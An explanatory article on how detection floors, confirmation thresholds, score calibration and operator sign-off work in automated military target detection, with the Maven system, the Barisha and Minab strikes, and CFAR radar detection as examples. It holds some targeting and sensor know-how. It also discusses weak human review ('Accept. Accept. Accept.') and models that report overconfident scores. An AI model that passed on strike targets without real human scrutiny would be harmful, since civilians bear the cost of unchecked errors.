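# Confidence floors and human confirmation thresholds in automated target detection

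## What happens to a detection before anyone acts on it?

Automated target detection uses software to find objects of military interest in images, video, radar returns or other sensor data. Armed forces want it because their sensors collect far more than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

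The software marks possible targets and gives each mark a confidence score, usually a number from 0 to 1. Many of the marks are wrong, so designers often set two cut-offs. If a score is below the lower cut-off, the system logs the mark but shows it to nobody. If a score is at or above the higher one, the system may recommend action, but an operator has to agree before anyone acts. Systems in policing, medicine and security screening work the same way.

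### From sensor to sign-off

In this example, whose scores and cut-offs are invented, a drone films a road and a detection model processes each frame of video. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition, describes the traditional model as two programs run in sequence. A prescreener lists anything in the frame that stands out from its background. A classifier then discards the clutter from that list and labels what remains. Because the classifier has limited computing capacity, the list has a limited length, and an object left off it never gets a label. In the chapter's illustration, one prescreener must send the classifier 8 candidates per frame to include 95% of the real targets, and a worse one must send 64. Many neural networks now do both jobs in one pass and produce the same kind of output.

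A detection consists of a marked place in the image, a class label and a confidence score. Suppose the model marks a spot under some trees as "truck" with a score of 0.62. That score can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its labels are correct. In that case, about 62% of the spots it marks as "truck" with this score would be trucks.

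The system first compares the truck's score of 0.62 with the detection floor, here 0.30. The score is above the floor, so a box appears on the operator's screen. If the truck had scored 0.20, the system would only have logged it. The system then compares the score with the confirmation threshold, here 0.80. The score is below the threshold, which puts the detection in the middle band. The operator can look at it, compare it with older imagery and monitor the location, but cannot use it for tasking, which means assigning a sensor, aircraft, patrol or weapon to act on a detection.

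A minute later the truck drives out of the shade and the model scores it 0.86. The system may now propose an action, such as sending a patrol aircraft for a closer look. A named operator accepts or rejects the proposal, and the system records that decision as the sign-off. Tasking can follow only if the operator accepts.

A detection can take three routes: the system logs it, shows it without permission to task, or proposes it for sign-off. Military settings for the two cut-offs are mostly secret, but commercial ones are sometimes public. Planet, which sells satellite imagery and detections of objects such as ships, states in *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?* that its detections carry scores from 0.3 to 1, so customers receive nothing scored below 0.3.

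### Counting right and wrong detections

To judge a cut-off, an evaluator needs to know what the images actually contain. The table below uses invented numbers for a model that searched 10,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a truck, and marked at most one place in each tile.

| | No detection | Logged only | Shown, no tasking | Proposed for sign-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in the tile | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
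| No truck in the tile | 8,795 | 985 | 110 | 10 | 9,900 |
| Total | 8,800 | 1,000 | 140 | 60 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of detections above a cut-off that are real targets. At the confirmation threshold it is 50 out of 60, or 83%. At the floor, which also lets through the middle band, it is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of real targets that the model detects above a cut-off. It is 50% at the threshold and 80% at the floor. *Definitions and Performance Measures* uses the field's older names, "probability of detection" for recall and "detection report reliability" for precision. High recall alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that marked every pixel would find every target.

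The false alarm rate is the number of false detections per unit of area, time or cells searched. Here it is 120 per 10,000 tiles at the floor and 10 per 10,000 at the threshold. Prevalence, the share of examined items that are targets, is 1%.

Precision also depends on prevalence. If the same model were used in a quieter district where only 10 tiles in 10,000 hold a truck, and it performed exactly as well on each kind of tile, about 5 of the trucks would reach the threshold, along with about 10 false detections. Precision at the threshold would drop from 83% to about 33%, although recall would not change and the false alarm rate would hardly change. An operator who had learned to expect five good proposals in six would now get one in three.

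These sums are less firm than they look, because somebody has to decide what counts as a false alarm. The textbook chapter points out that a single rock in a video could count as 30 false alarms per second, or as one, depending on the counting rule. If a model looking for military trucks marks a civilian truck of the same make, the evaluator needs a rule for that too. The chapter also acknowledges that the record of what was in the image is itself mostly expert opinion. Very low rates are almost impossible to measure, because to verify 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, a tester would have to establish what was present across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

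Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Plotting the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool that radar engineers developed in the 1950s. A designer can pick a point on the curve and read off the cut-off that produces it. However, the curve describes performance on the test images, and the same chapter warns that a given threshold on an operational system carries "no assurance" of the planned performance on new data.

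### The error each gate is meant to stop

The floor reduces the number of false detections the operator has to review. In the table's example, it keeps 1,000 boxes off the screen. Of these, 985 are wrong and 15 are real trucks that remain in a log. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory survey, Ratches (2011) reported that ground combat could produce enough false alarms to make the operator switch the aid off. A milder and more common reaction is alert fatigue, in which operators respond to alerts more slowly, less strongly or not at all after many false or unimportant ones.

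The confirmation threshold is meant to prevent action on weak evidence. An operator looking at the middle band sees 140 boxes, of which 110 are wrong. Some of the 30 real trucks may be worth watching, and a clearer view may later lift their scores over the threshold. Sending an aircraft or a weapon after any of the 140 based on the score alone would be a mistake nearly four times in five. A mistaken shot also endangers the side that fires it because, as Ratches notes, it reveals the firing platform's position and invites return fire.

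Operator sign-off is meant to catch the model's high-confidence errors. Ten of the 60 proposals are wrong, and each has a high score. Raising the threshold would remove some of them, but also some real trucks. To catch the errors, the operator needs information the model lacks, such as that a convoy of aid trucks is due on that road or that the shape in the image is a wreck that has been there since spring. If the operator catches seven of the ten and accepts all 50 real trucks, 3 of the 60 decisions are still wrong. The residual error after review, which is the probability that a decision is still wrong after a person has checked it, is then 5%. If the operator accepts every proposal, it stays at 17%. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself.

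Having an operator look at the same picture may add less than expected. The model and the operator often receive the sensor's data by different paths, and the operator's version can be poorer. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a recognizer that takes in 14-bit images at 120 frames a second while the human watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second with boxes drawn over it. That operator cannot check a detection just by looking at the video more closely, and has to draw on other sensors, other reports, or knowledge of the place.

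The model gave no score to the five trucks in the table's first column, so none of the gates applies to them and there is nothing to log, show or propose.

### Why the top band gets a person too

Business software commonly uses two cut-offs with a band between them, but usually the other way round. Deepchecks' *Threshold Detection*, documentation for a tool that evaluates the output of AI systems, describes a set-up in which the software labels everything above the upper cut-off "good" and everything below the lower one "bad", and leaves only the scores in between for manual review. *Setting custom confidence score thresholds*, from the documentation of the data-processing service super.ai, describes a simpler version that accepts high-confidence answers automatically and sends low-confidence ones to a person. In UiPath's *Selecting label confidence thresholds*, on sorting incoming customer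 messages, the threshold is the score at which the automation accepts the model's label and proceeds.

For sorting messages, it is sensible to have people skip the thousands of easy cases and check only those the model is unsure about, where an hour of checking corrects the most errors.

Whether the easy cases deserve a reader depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a high-scoring item is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *r* the cost of one review. Checking the item is worth the trouble when

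*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

If 2% of high-scoring items are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, review prevents an average of one error per 100 checks. It is therefore worthwhile only if an error is worse than the burden of 100 checks. A misfiled message that takes ten minutes to correct does not justify 100 one-minute checks. A strike on the wrong vehicle easily does, and would justify review even if the model were wrong only once in ten thousand times. People killed in a strike cannot be brought back, whereas someone who receives a misfiled message will eventually forward it to the right desk.

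This is why a pipeline with grave consequences keeps a person at the top band. It also explains why the middle band can do with less: a detection there leads to no action, so an error costs a missed chance and not a wrongful strike. (A missed chance can also be grave, if what was missed is a missile launcher.)

The least reliable term in the inequality is *c*. If reviewers approve by habit, *c* drops towards zero and the check adds almost nothing, however large the loss. The business design sends its reviewers hard cases, which gives them a reason to pay attention. But an operator at the top band sees mostly correct proposals, which makes it hard to stay suspicious.

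Military engineers have long had separate names for systems with and without this last check. Ratches calls it aided target recognition when the software annotates an image and a person makes the final decision. He calls it automatic target recognition when the machine runs on its own, as when a missile's seeker picks out the target in the last phase of flight. The gate described here belongs to the aided kind. A system that acts without a person's sign-off on detections above the upper cut-off is automatic, however high that cut-off is set.

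### Maven, the largest working example

The best-documented military system of this kind is the Pentagon's Maven, a name that refers to both a project and a software platform. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, produces detection models. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, is the platform where people view and work with the models' output.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes how the team rushed algorithms for drone video to Somalia by the end of 2017. The special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. The models later helped somewhat, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong, which means precision was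 below 50%. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of the technology's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that it reduced harm.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, took over the imagery side in January 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the models detect, identify and characterize objects in imagery and video, and their detections feed several other platforms besides Palantir's. The agency also says their accuracy meets or exceeds human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no figures. If that is right, the models have improved greatly since Somalia. Their precision in a particular valley in a particular month would still be uncertain, because of the problems with prevalence and test data described earlier.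 *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes soldiers' account of once noticing that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed. They went to the developers, who improved it. A fixed cut-off would not have helped, because a change in the weather can alter the scores themselves.

The Maven Smart System displays a detection from satellite or drone imagery inside a yellow box. Analysts review and validate the models' labels in the same interface. The platform also brings in radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The Kentucky National Guard says that its 138th Field Artillery Brigade uses Maven and an NGA search tool to scan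 for enemy systems, and that Maven is not replacing the intelligence analyst's job.

After validation, a detection goes through a chain of decisions. Probasco describes software that highlights images for intelligence analysts, then passes the case to the decision-makers who choose targets, to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Soldiers practised the whole sequence in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. They found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out those that were not lawful and valid, ranked the rest, assigned them to units and fired. The chain of command must approve a request to strike. So Maven has at least two human checks after the model, one on the label ("is this a launcher?") and one on the action ("should we hit it?"). The second includes legal and tactical questions that people cannot answer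 from a confidence score.

CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the strike, all on one platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those hand-offs were slow, but they presumably also gave a few more people a chance to object.

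With the platform, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 split those decisions, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per target. One officer quoted by Kraus recalled the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The comparison with Iraq covers speed and staffing but not how many of the accepted detections were wrong.

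Maven has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had over 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All the main US armed services use it, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to every command (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Much of the growth came with the war against Iran, where, according to Stanley, the platform helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, with more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. That total includes targets found through every source of intelligence and only those that were struck, so it can't be used to work out how many detections people saw or what share they rejected.

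O'Connor (2026) wrote in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials have since suggested the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, accepts that the speed is useful but argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

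Maven's cut-offs are not public. Official and independent accounts describe the models, the yellow boxes and the human approvals, but they do not specify the score at which a box appears, or whether an object must reach a separate, higher score before a user can nominate it as a target. Maven may have only one numerical cut-off and leave everything above it to people. The accounts also do not reveal whether the user sees the score, whether the settings differ between a tank and a pickup truck, who may change them during a war, or what happens to detections that fall below them. Some of this secrecy has an obvious reason, since an adversary who knew the settings could try to stay under them. Probasco judged the details of the system inappropriate to publish while it was in operation. The project has also been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget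 is classified, so outsiders have no figures from which to estimate how many wrong detections reach a Maven operator.

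## What does a confidence score tell the operator?

Even someone who knew Maven's cut-offs could not judge them without knowing how often detections with a given score are right. Among boxes marked "truck, 0.86", the share that are trucks could be 86%, 60% or 8%, depending on how engineers trained the model, what they counted as correct in testing, and where people now use it.

### How a detector produces the number

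Most current detectors are neural networks. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes how they usually recognize targets. The network filters an image through many layers to extract useful patterns, then marks each detection with a box. Designers intend each detection's score to express confidence that the box contains a relevant target.

For each box, the network first computes a raw number, called a logit, which can be of any size. A fixed formula then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With a single class, the formula is

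score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)),

so a logit of 0 becomes 0.50 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90. The result looks like a probability whatever the network has learned.

Training gives the score some connection to real frequencies. People label the objects in a collection of images, and a program adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, called the loss, for disagreeing with the labels. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is lowest on average when the score equals the true frequency. If half of the blurry shapes of some kind are trucks, a score of 0.50 gives the lowest average loss for those shapes.

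Several things weaken that connection. A large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly, after which it can reduce the loss only by pushing its scores closer to 0 and 1. It then gives equally extreme scores to new images, on which it makes more mistakes, a problem engineers call overconfidence. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, credits Guo and colleagues with the finding that deep networks are systematically overconfident. It adds that detectors are harder to calibrate than ordinary classifiers, because their scores also depend on how well the box fits and on how much more background than objects there is.

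*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) studies a family of detectors that output a fixed number of boxes for every image, typically hundreds, even if the image contains only three trucks. Nearly all the boxes have to count as background, so designers commonly give background errors less weight in the training loss, such as one tenth. With that weight, the loss for a shape with an even chance of being a truck is lowest at a score of 0.91 instead of 0.50.

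Park and colleagues also found that the network scores boxes on the same object very differently. Training pairs each real object with one box and penalizes high scores on all the others. The network learns to give one box per object a well-calibrated score and the rest scores close to zero, even when they fit the object accurately. A box that scores 0.03 may therefore accurately outline a truck that another box already represents. Once the model is in use, there are no labels to identify the calibrated box. Engineers usually keep the boxes that score above some value, such as 0.3 or 0.7. A cut-off of 0.3 selects the calibrated boxes in some of these detectors, but Park and colleagues warn that it may not in others.

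The last step, in which software tidies the output, can change the scores again. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that this step moved object scores from too low to too high in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. *Beyond Classification* (2023) measured several detectors and concluded that modern ones are "intrinsically miscalibrated".

### Comparing scores with outcomes

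To check calibration, an evaluator runs the model on labelled images that it did not train on, groups the detections by score, and calculates the share of each group that is correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the group's average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. This table shows invented results for 1,000 detections.

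| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the detections. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.135. The largest gap is in the top group, the only one that can lead to tasking if the confirmation threshold is 0.80. But that group has the fewest detections, so it adds less to the total than either of the others. A buyer who sees only the total could miss the gap that matters most.

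A detector's measured calibration also depends on the score cut-off the evaluator uses. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors on everyday photographs. One was the worst calibrated of the five when they counted detections scored above 0.30, but the best when they counted only those above 0.70. So a developer's calibration figure is of little use to an operator unless the developer measured it at the cut-offs the operator uses.

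The calculation leaves out objects that the model missed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this as a drawback of three measures designed for detectors. Park and colleagues note that a developer can get a better figure by discarding nearly every detection. They propose grouping results by real object, so that a missed truck counts as an error.

Most evaluators count a detection as correct only if the model's box overlaps the true one enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and commonly require at least 0.5.

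That overlap rule works badly for tiny objects, as *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) found with infrared drone images of people. If the model draws a 32-by-96-pixel box two pixels too far to the side and one too far up, the IoU is 0.87. The same error with a 4-by-12-pixel box gives an IoU of 0.30, so the detection counts as wrong although the box is plainly on the person. Zhang and Su also used a distance-based measure, which does not penalize small boxes this way. It accepted 83.8% of the detections that had failed the overlap rule and had no other person nearby to cause confusion.

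They then tested a training method that pulls scores towards correctness as defined by overlap, and it made calibration worse than no correction. Using the distance measure as the goal gave better-calibrated scores than using overlap, with almost no change in detection accuracy. A score calibrated to the overlap rule partly reflects a two-pixel difference that does not matter to an operator who wants to know whether someone is standing in a field.

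Military imagery has the same difficulty, and it is often more severe. The people in Zhang and Su's images cover 0.09% of the picture on average. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of NGA, told The Cipher Brief that the objects his agency has to identify from space take up about 0.02% of the view.

### Repairing the scores

The simplest repairs convert the model's scores without changing the model. Temperature scaling, which *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as the most widely deployed method of this kind, divides every logit by one number, the temperature. An engineer chooses the temperature that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled images. At a temperature of 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. For a detector with one class, the order of the detections stays the same.

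Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the share of correct detections found around that score, while ensuring that the converted scores never fall as the original scores rise. Kuzucu and colleagues used it to reduce one detector's calibration error from 12.8 percentage points to 1.3. A rival method that builds calibration into training left an error of 8.7 points. However, when they fitted the isotonic conversion on a different collection of photographs, the error was 14.2 points, slightly worse than with no conversion.

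More recent work confirms both parts of that result. Zhang and Su found that isotonic regression improved calibration further even after they had corrected the training goal. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well detectors' scores indicate whether a region of an image is occupied. For boxes of one size, the calibration error was 0.99 before recalibration, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.002 after Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. The improvement disappeared on boxes of other sizes. The study attributes the problem to detectors giving no probability that a region is empty, which leaves nothing to calibrate. An operator looking at a stretch of road without boxes therefore has no score for how likely it is to be empty.

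Recalibrating a model can also move detections across a cut-off. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a drone detector that was already well calibrated, and the calibration error rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. The fitted temperature was 0.626, which pushes low scores lower. With the cut-offs unchanged, the number of detections above the lowest one, 0.001, fell from 102,801 to 41,000. The cut-off for tracking a drone was 0.3. With a single logit per detection, that temperature turns an original score of 0.37 into 0.30, so detections that had scored between 0.30 and 0.37 would no longer qualify for tracking. Anyone who recalibrates a fielded model has to set both the detection floor and the confirmation threshold again, or the change will silently alter what operators see and what they may act on.

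### When targets are rarer than in the test images

A well-calibrated score becomes misleading if targets are rarer in the field than in the images used for calibration. Developers have good reason to use images with many targets, since images of empty ground contain little information about what targets look like. But the score then reflects the high prevalence of targets in those images.

The correction is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing an image are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more often a target produces such an image than a non-target does. To move a score to a new place, one divides out the old starting odds and multiplies in the new ones:

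true odds = score odds × deployment odds / training odds.

Suppose half the items in the calibration images were targets, so the training odds were 1. In the field 1% of items are targets, so the deployment odds are 1 to 99. A score of 0.9 then gives true odds of 9 × (1/99) / 1, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. The next table repeats the calculation for other scores and prevalences, still assuming that half the calibration items were targets.

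| Score | 50% targets | 10% targets | 1% targets | 0.1% targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 31% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the operator would need a score of about 0.9975 to be right four times in five. Few people would guess that 0.99 and 0.9975 differ so much in meaning, and a screen that rounds to two decimals would show them as 0.99 and 1.00.

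In wartime nobody knows how common targets are, and an opponent tries to conceal it. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the planner assumed 1%, a score of 0.9 means a less than 1% chance that the item is a target, instead of 8%. The planner must also estimate prevalence among the items the software scores. If it scores only shapes that already resemble vehicles, targets make up a larger share of those shapes than of all map tiles.

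### Weather, terrain, new sensors and decoys

The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and that targets and non-targets still produce the same scores. Weather can break that assumption. Fog removes detail, and for a model to stay calibrated, its scores would have to fall as fast as its accuracy. *Cal-DETR* (2023) tested a detector trained specifically for good calibration. Its calibration error was 8.4 percentage points on clear city streets, 11.9 on foggy streets and 11.4 on a different collection of driving images. Accuracy, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, fell from 28.4 to 17.6 in the fog. Kuzucu and colleagues later halved the error on clear streets by training the same kind of model for longer on larger images, so some of the original error came from how the model was trained.

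The public figures for Maven cover only accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, while human analysts identified 84%. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30%. NGA later said its models match or exceed people, which suggests those numbers are out of date. If Maven's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy, operators had a warning; if not, detections made in a snowstorm looked as trustworthy as those made in clear weather.

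Detectors use a target's surroundings, so new terrain can change the confidence score. Zhang and Su put the same infrared image of a person on different backgrounds and found that the score changed. At low resolution, warm pavement or a recently parked car can resemble a pedestrian. A model that learned what people look like against cool grass may give the wrong scores in a city.

A new sensor changes every pixel because it has its own sharpness, noise and range of brightness. Engineers fitted the conversion from score to probability on images from the old sensor, so they have to refit it on labelled images from the new one. Until they have enough of those images, the scores can still rank detections, though perhaps badly, but they aren't reliable as probabilities.

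Decoys are harder to deal with because someone designs them to get high scores. A score of 0.95 for a convincing dummy launcher may be reasonable given the image. Calibration images without decoys contain no false detections of this kind, so the precision measured on them is too high for places where decoys are used.

Conformal prediction methods go beyond a calibrated score by giving a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right label. Suppose an engineer wants the set to include the right type 95% of the time and has 999 labelled vehicles that the model did not train on. The engineer records the score the model gave each vehicle's true type and takes the 950th highest, say 0.15. For each new vehicle, the system lists every type that scores at least 0.15. If "truck" scores 0.60, "launcher" 0.25 and "bus" 0.10, the operator sees "truck or launcher".

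Averaged over many such vehicles, the list will include the true type at least 95% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. In *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, Mukama (2024) addresses the related task of giving a region for an object's location, with pedestrians and vehicles as examples.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new vehicles and the 999 old ones is equally likely. Fog, unfamiliar terrain, a new camera and decoys all make the new examples differ systematically from the old ones, and the 95% then no longer holds. Some versions of the method give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new conditions, but an engineer has to know how the conditions changed to use them.

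Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If 90% of the vehicles are trucks and the rest are launchers, the list can be right for 98% of the trucks but only 68% of the launchers and still reach 95% overall. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a selected group, such as the detections that pass the confirmation threshold. If an operator sees only those detections, far more than 5% of their lists could be wrong.

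### Present, identified, lawful to attack

Three claims must be true before an attack on a detected object: an object is there, it is of the stated type, and the attacker may lawfully attack it. Some detectors estimate the first two separately and multiply the results, so a score of 0.72 might combine 0.9 for "there is an object" with 0.8 for "if so, it is a truck". Others produce a single number directly. Either way, the operator cannot tell from 0.72 whether the doubt is about the object's presence or its type.

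The score does not cover the third claim. Whether an attack is lawful depends on who is using the object, why and when, on the harm that nearby civilians would suffer, and on a legal rule for cases of doubt. The image doesn't show most of this. If a developer added a class called "hostile vehicle", the model would learn to reproduce the judgments of the people who labelled the training images, and a high score would mean that they would probably have called this vehicle hostile too. Whitworth described the targeting mission as telling "combatants from non-combatants", and said he always looks for several overlapping sources instead of relying on one.

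In 2019 a correct detection may have led to the deaths of civilians. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that most American surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat later told NPR that the three were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press.

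The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the event became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly marked a vehicle, and a test of detection accuracy would record no mistake. A stricter threshold would have protected the men only if it had hidden their vehicle altogether, since a clear view of a civilian's van can score 0.99 as "vehicle". The missing information was who was inside and why they were on that road.

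A different kind of information was missing when a US missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

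Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

Two officials told The Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the US military's preliminary inquiry found the United States had carried out the attack. Sources in a CNN story carried by KEYT blamed outdated intelligence, at least partly, and an official described failures going back years. In one case, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the systems involved did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. US records listed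 the building as a naval facility.

A UN fact-finding mission went further in September 2026, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Antiwar.com article *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission considered the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the US had acted recklessly. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's own findings were still secret in mid-October and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were telling staff that publication would have to wait until after the November elections.

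AI's role in the strike on a school in Iran remains unresolved. US officials said investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to a New York Times story that ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said people were responsible. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the campaign's top-priority targets. Both accounts could be true if Maven passed on a target that people had recorded wrongly years before.

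A confidence score would have been little protection in that case. A detector could have correctly marked the school as "building" with a score of 0.99, while the words "naval facility" came from an old database entry with no score. The evidence against the entry was in newer satellite images. According to the New York Times story, intelligence officers are expected to check old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against imagery or data from NGA.

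## How is the detection floor set, and what is lost below it?

A designer can set the detection floor without knowing how often a detection scored 0.30 is a real target. The floor controls how many detections reach the screen, so the scores only have to rank likely targets above unlikely ones. Radar engineers usually choose how many false alarms they will accept and calculate the cut-off from that. A team that searches imagery can also base the floor on how many detections its operators have time to review.

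### Fixing the false alarm rate

A radar divides the area it searches into cells and measures the strength of the echo from each. Waves, rain and rough ground also reflect the signal, so even a cell without a target returns some echo, which engineers call clutter. Clutter is stronger on a rough sea than on a calm one, so a fixed cut-off low enough to detect small boats on a calm day would fill the screen with false alarms in a storm.

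The usual solution is constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, in which the cut-off moves with the clutter. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, traces it to the 1960s. To test a cell, the radar averages the echoes from *N* nearby reference cells. It leaves out the cells right next to the tested one, because a large target can spill over into them. It then multiplies the average by a fixed number and reports a detection if the echo in the tested cell is stronger than the result.

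The multiplier is calculated from a model of the clutter. In the classic model, clutter has an exponential distribution, so weak echoes are common and stronger ones are increasingly rare. If the clutter's mean strength is *m*, a cell containing only clutter exceeds a level *t* with probability e^(−*t*/*m*). An engineer who knew *m* could therefore get a false alarm probability of *P* by setting *t* to *m* × ln(1/*P*).

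The radar doesn't know *m*, so it sets the cut-off at τ times the sum of the reference echoes. For any particular set of reference echoes, the chance of a false alarm is then e^(−τ × sum/*m*). This is a product of *N* factors, one for each reference cell. Averaged over all the values that an exponential echo can take, each factor equals 1/(1 + τ). If the cells are independent, the overall probability is

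*P* = 1 / (1 + τ)^*N*.

The clutter level *m* has dropped out, which is why the false alarm rate stays constant. Solving for τ gives *P*^(−1/*N*) − 1. Since the sum is *N* times the mean,

cut-off = mean of the reference cells × *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1).

The table applies this rule, with 16 reference cells, to a radar that tests ten million cells per scan. The last column gives the chance of detecting a target whose average echo is ten times as strong as the clutter, calculated with Weinberg's formula.

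| False alarm probability per cell | Multiplier | False alarms per scan | Chance of detecting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.45 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.86 | 100 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21.94 | 10 | 15% |

Going from the first row to the last removes 99% of the false alarms and more than half of the detections of this fairly weak target.

Part of each multiplier compensates for not knowing the clutter level exactly. If the level were known, the multiplier for one false alarm in 10,000 would be 9.21 instead of 12.45. Using more reference cells narrows the gap. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array Using FMCW Radar* (2025), which applies the same rule to simulated radar data, uses 56 cells, which would give a multiplier of 10.01 at this false-alarm rate. But more cells cover a wider area, where the clutter is less likely to be uniform.

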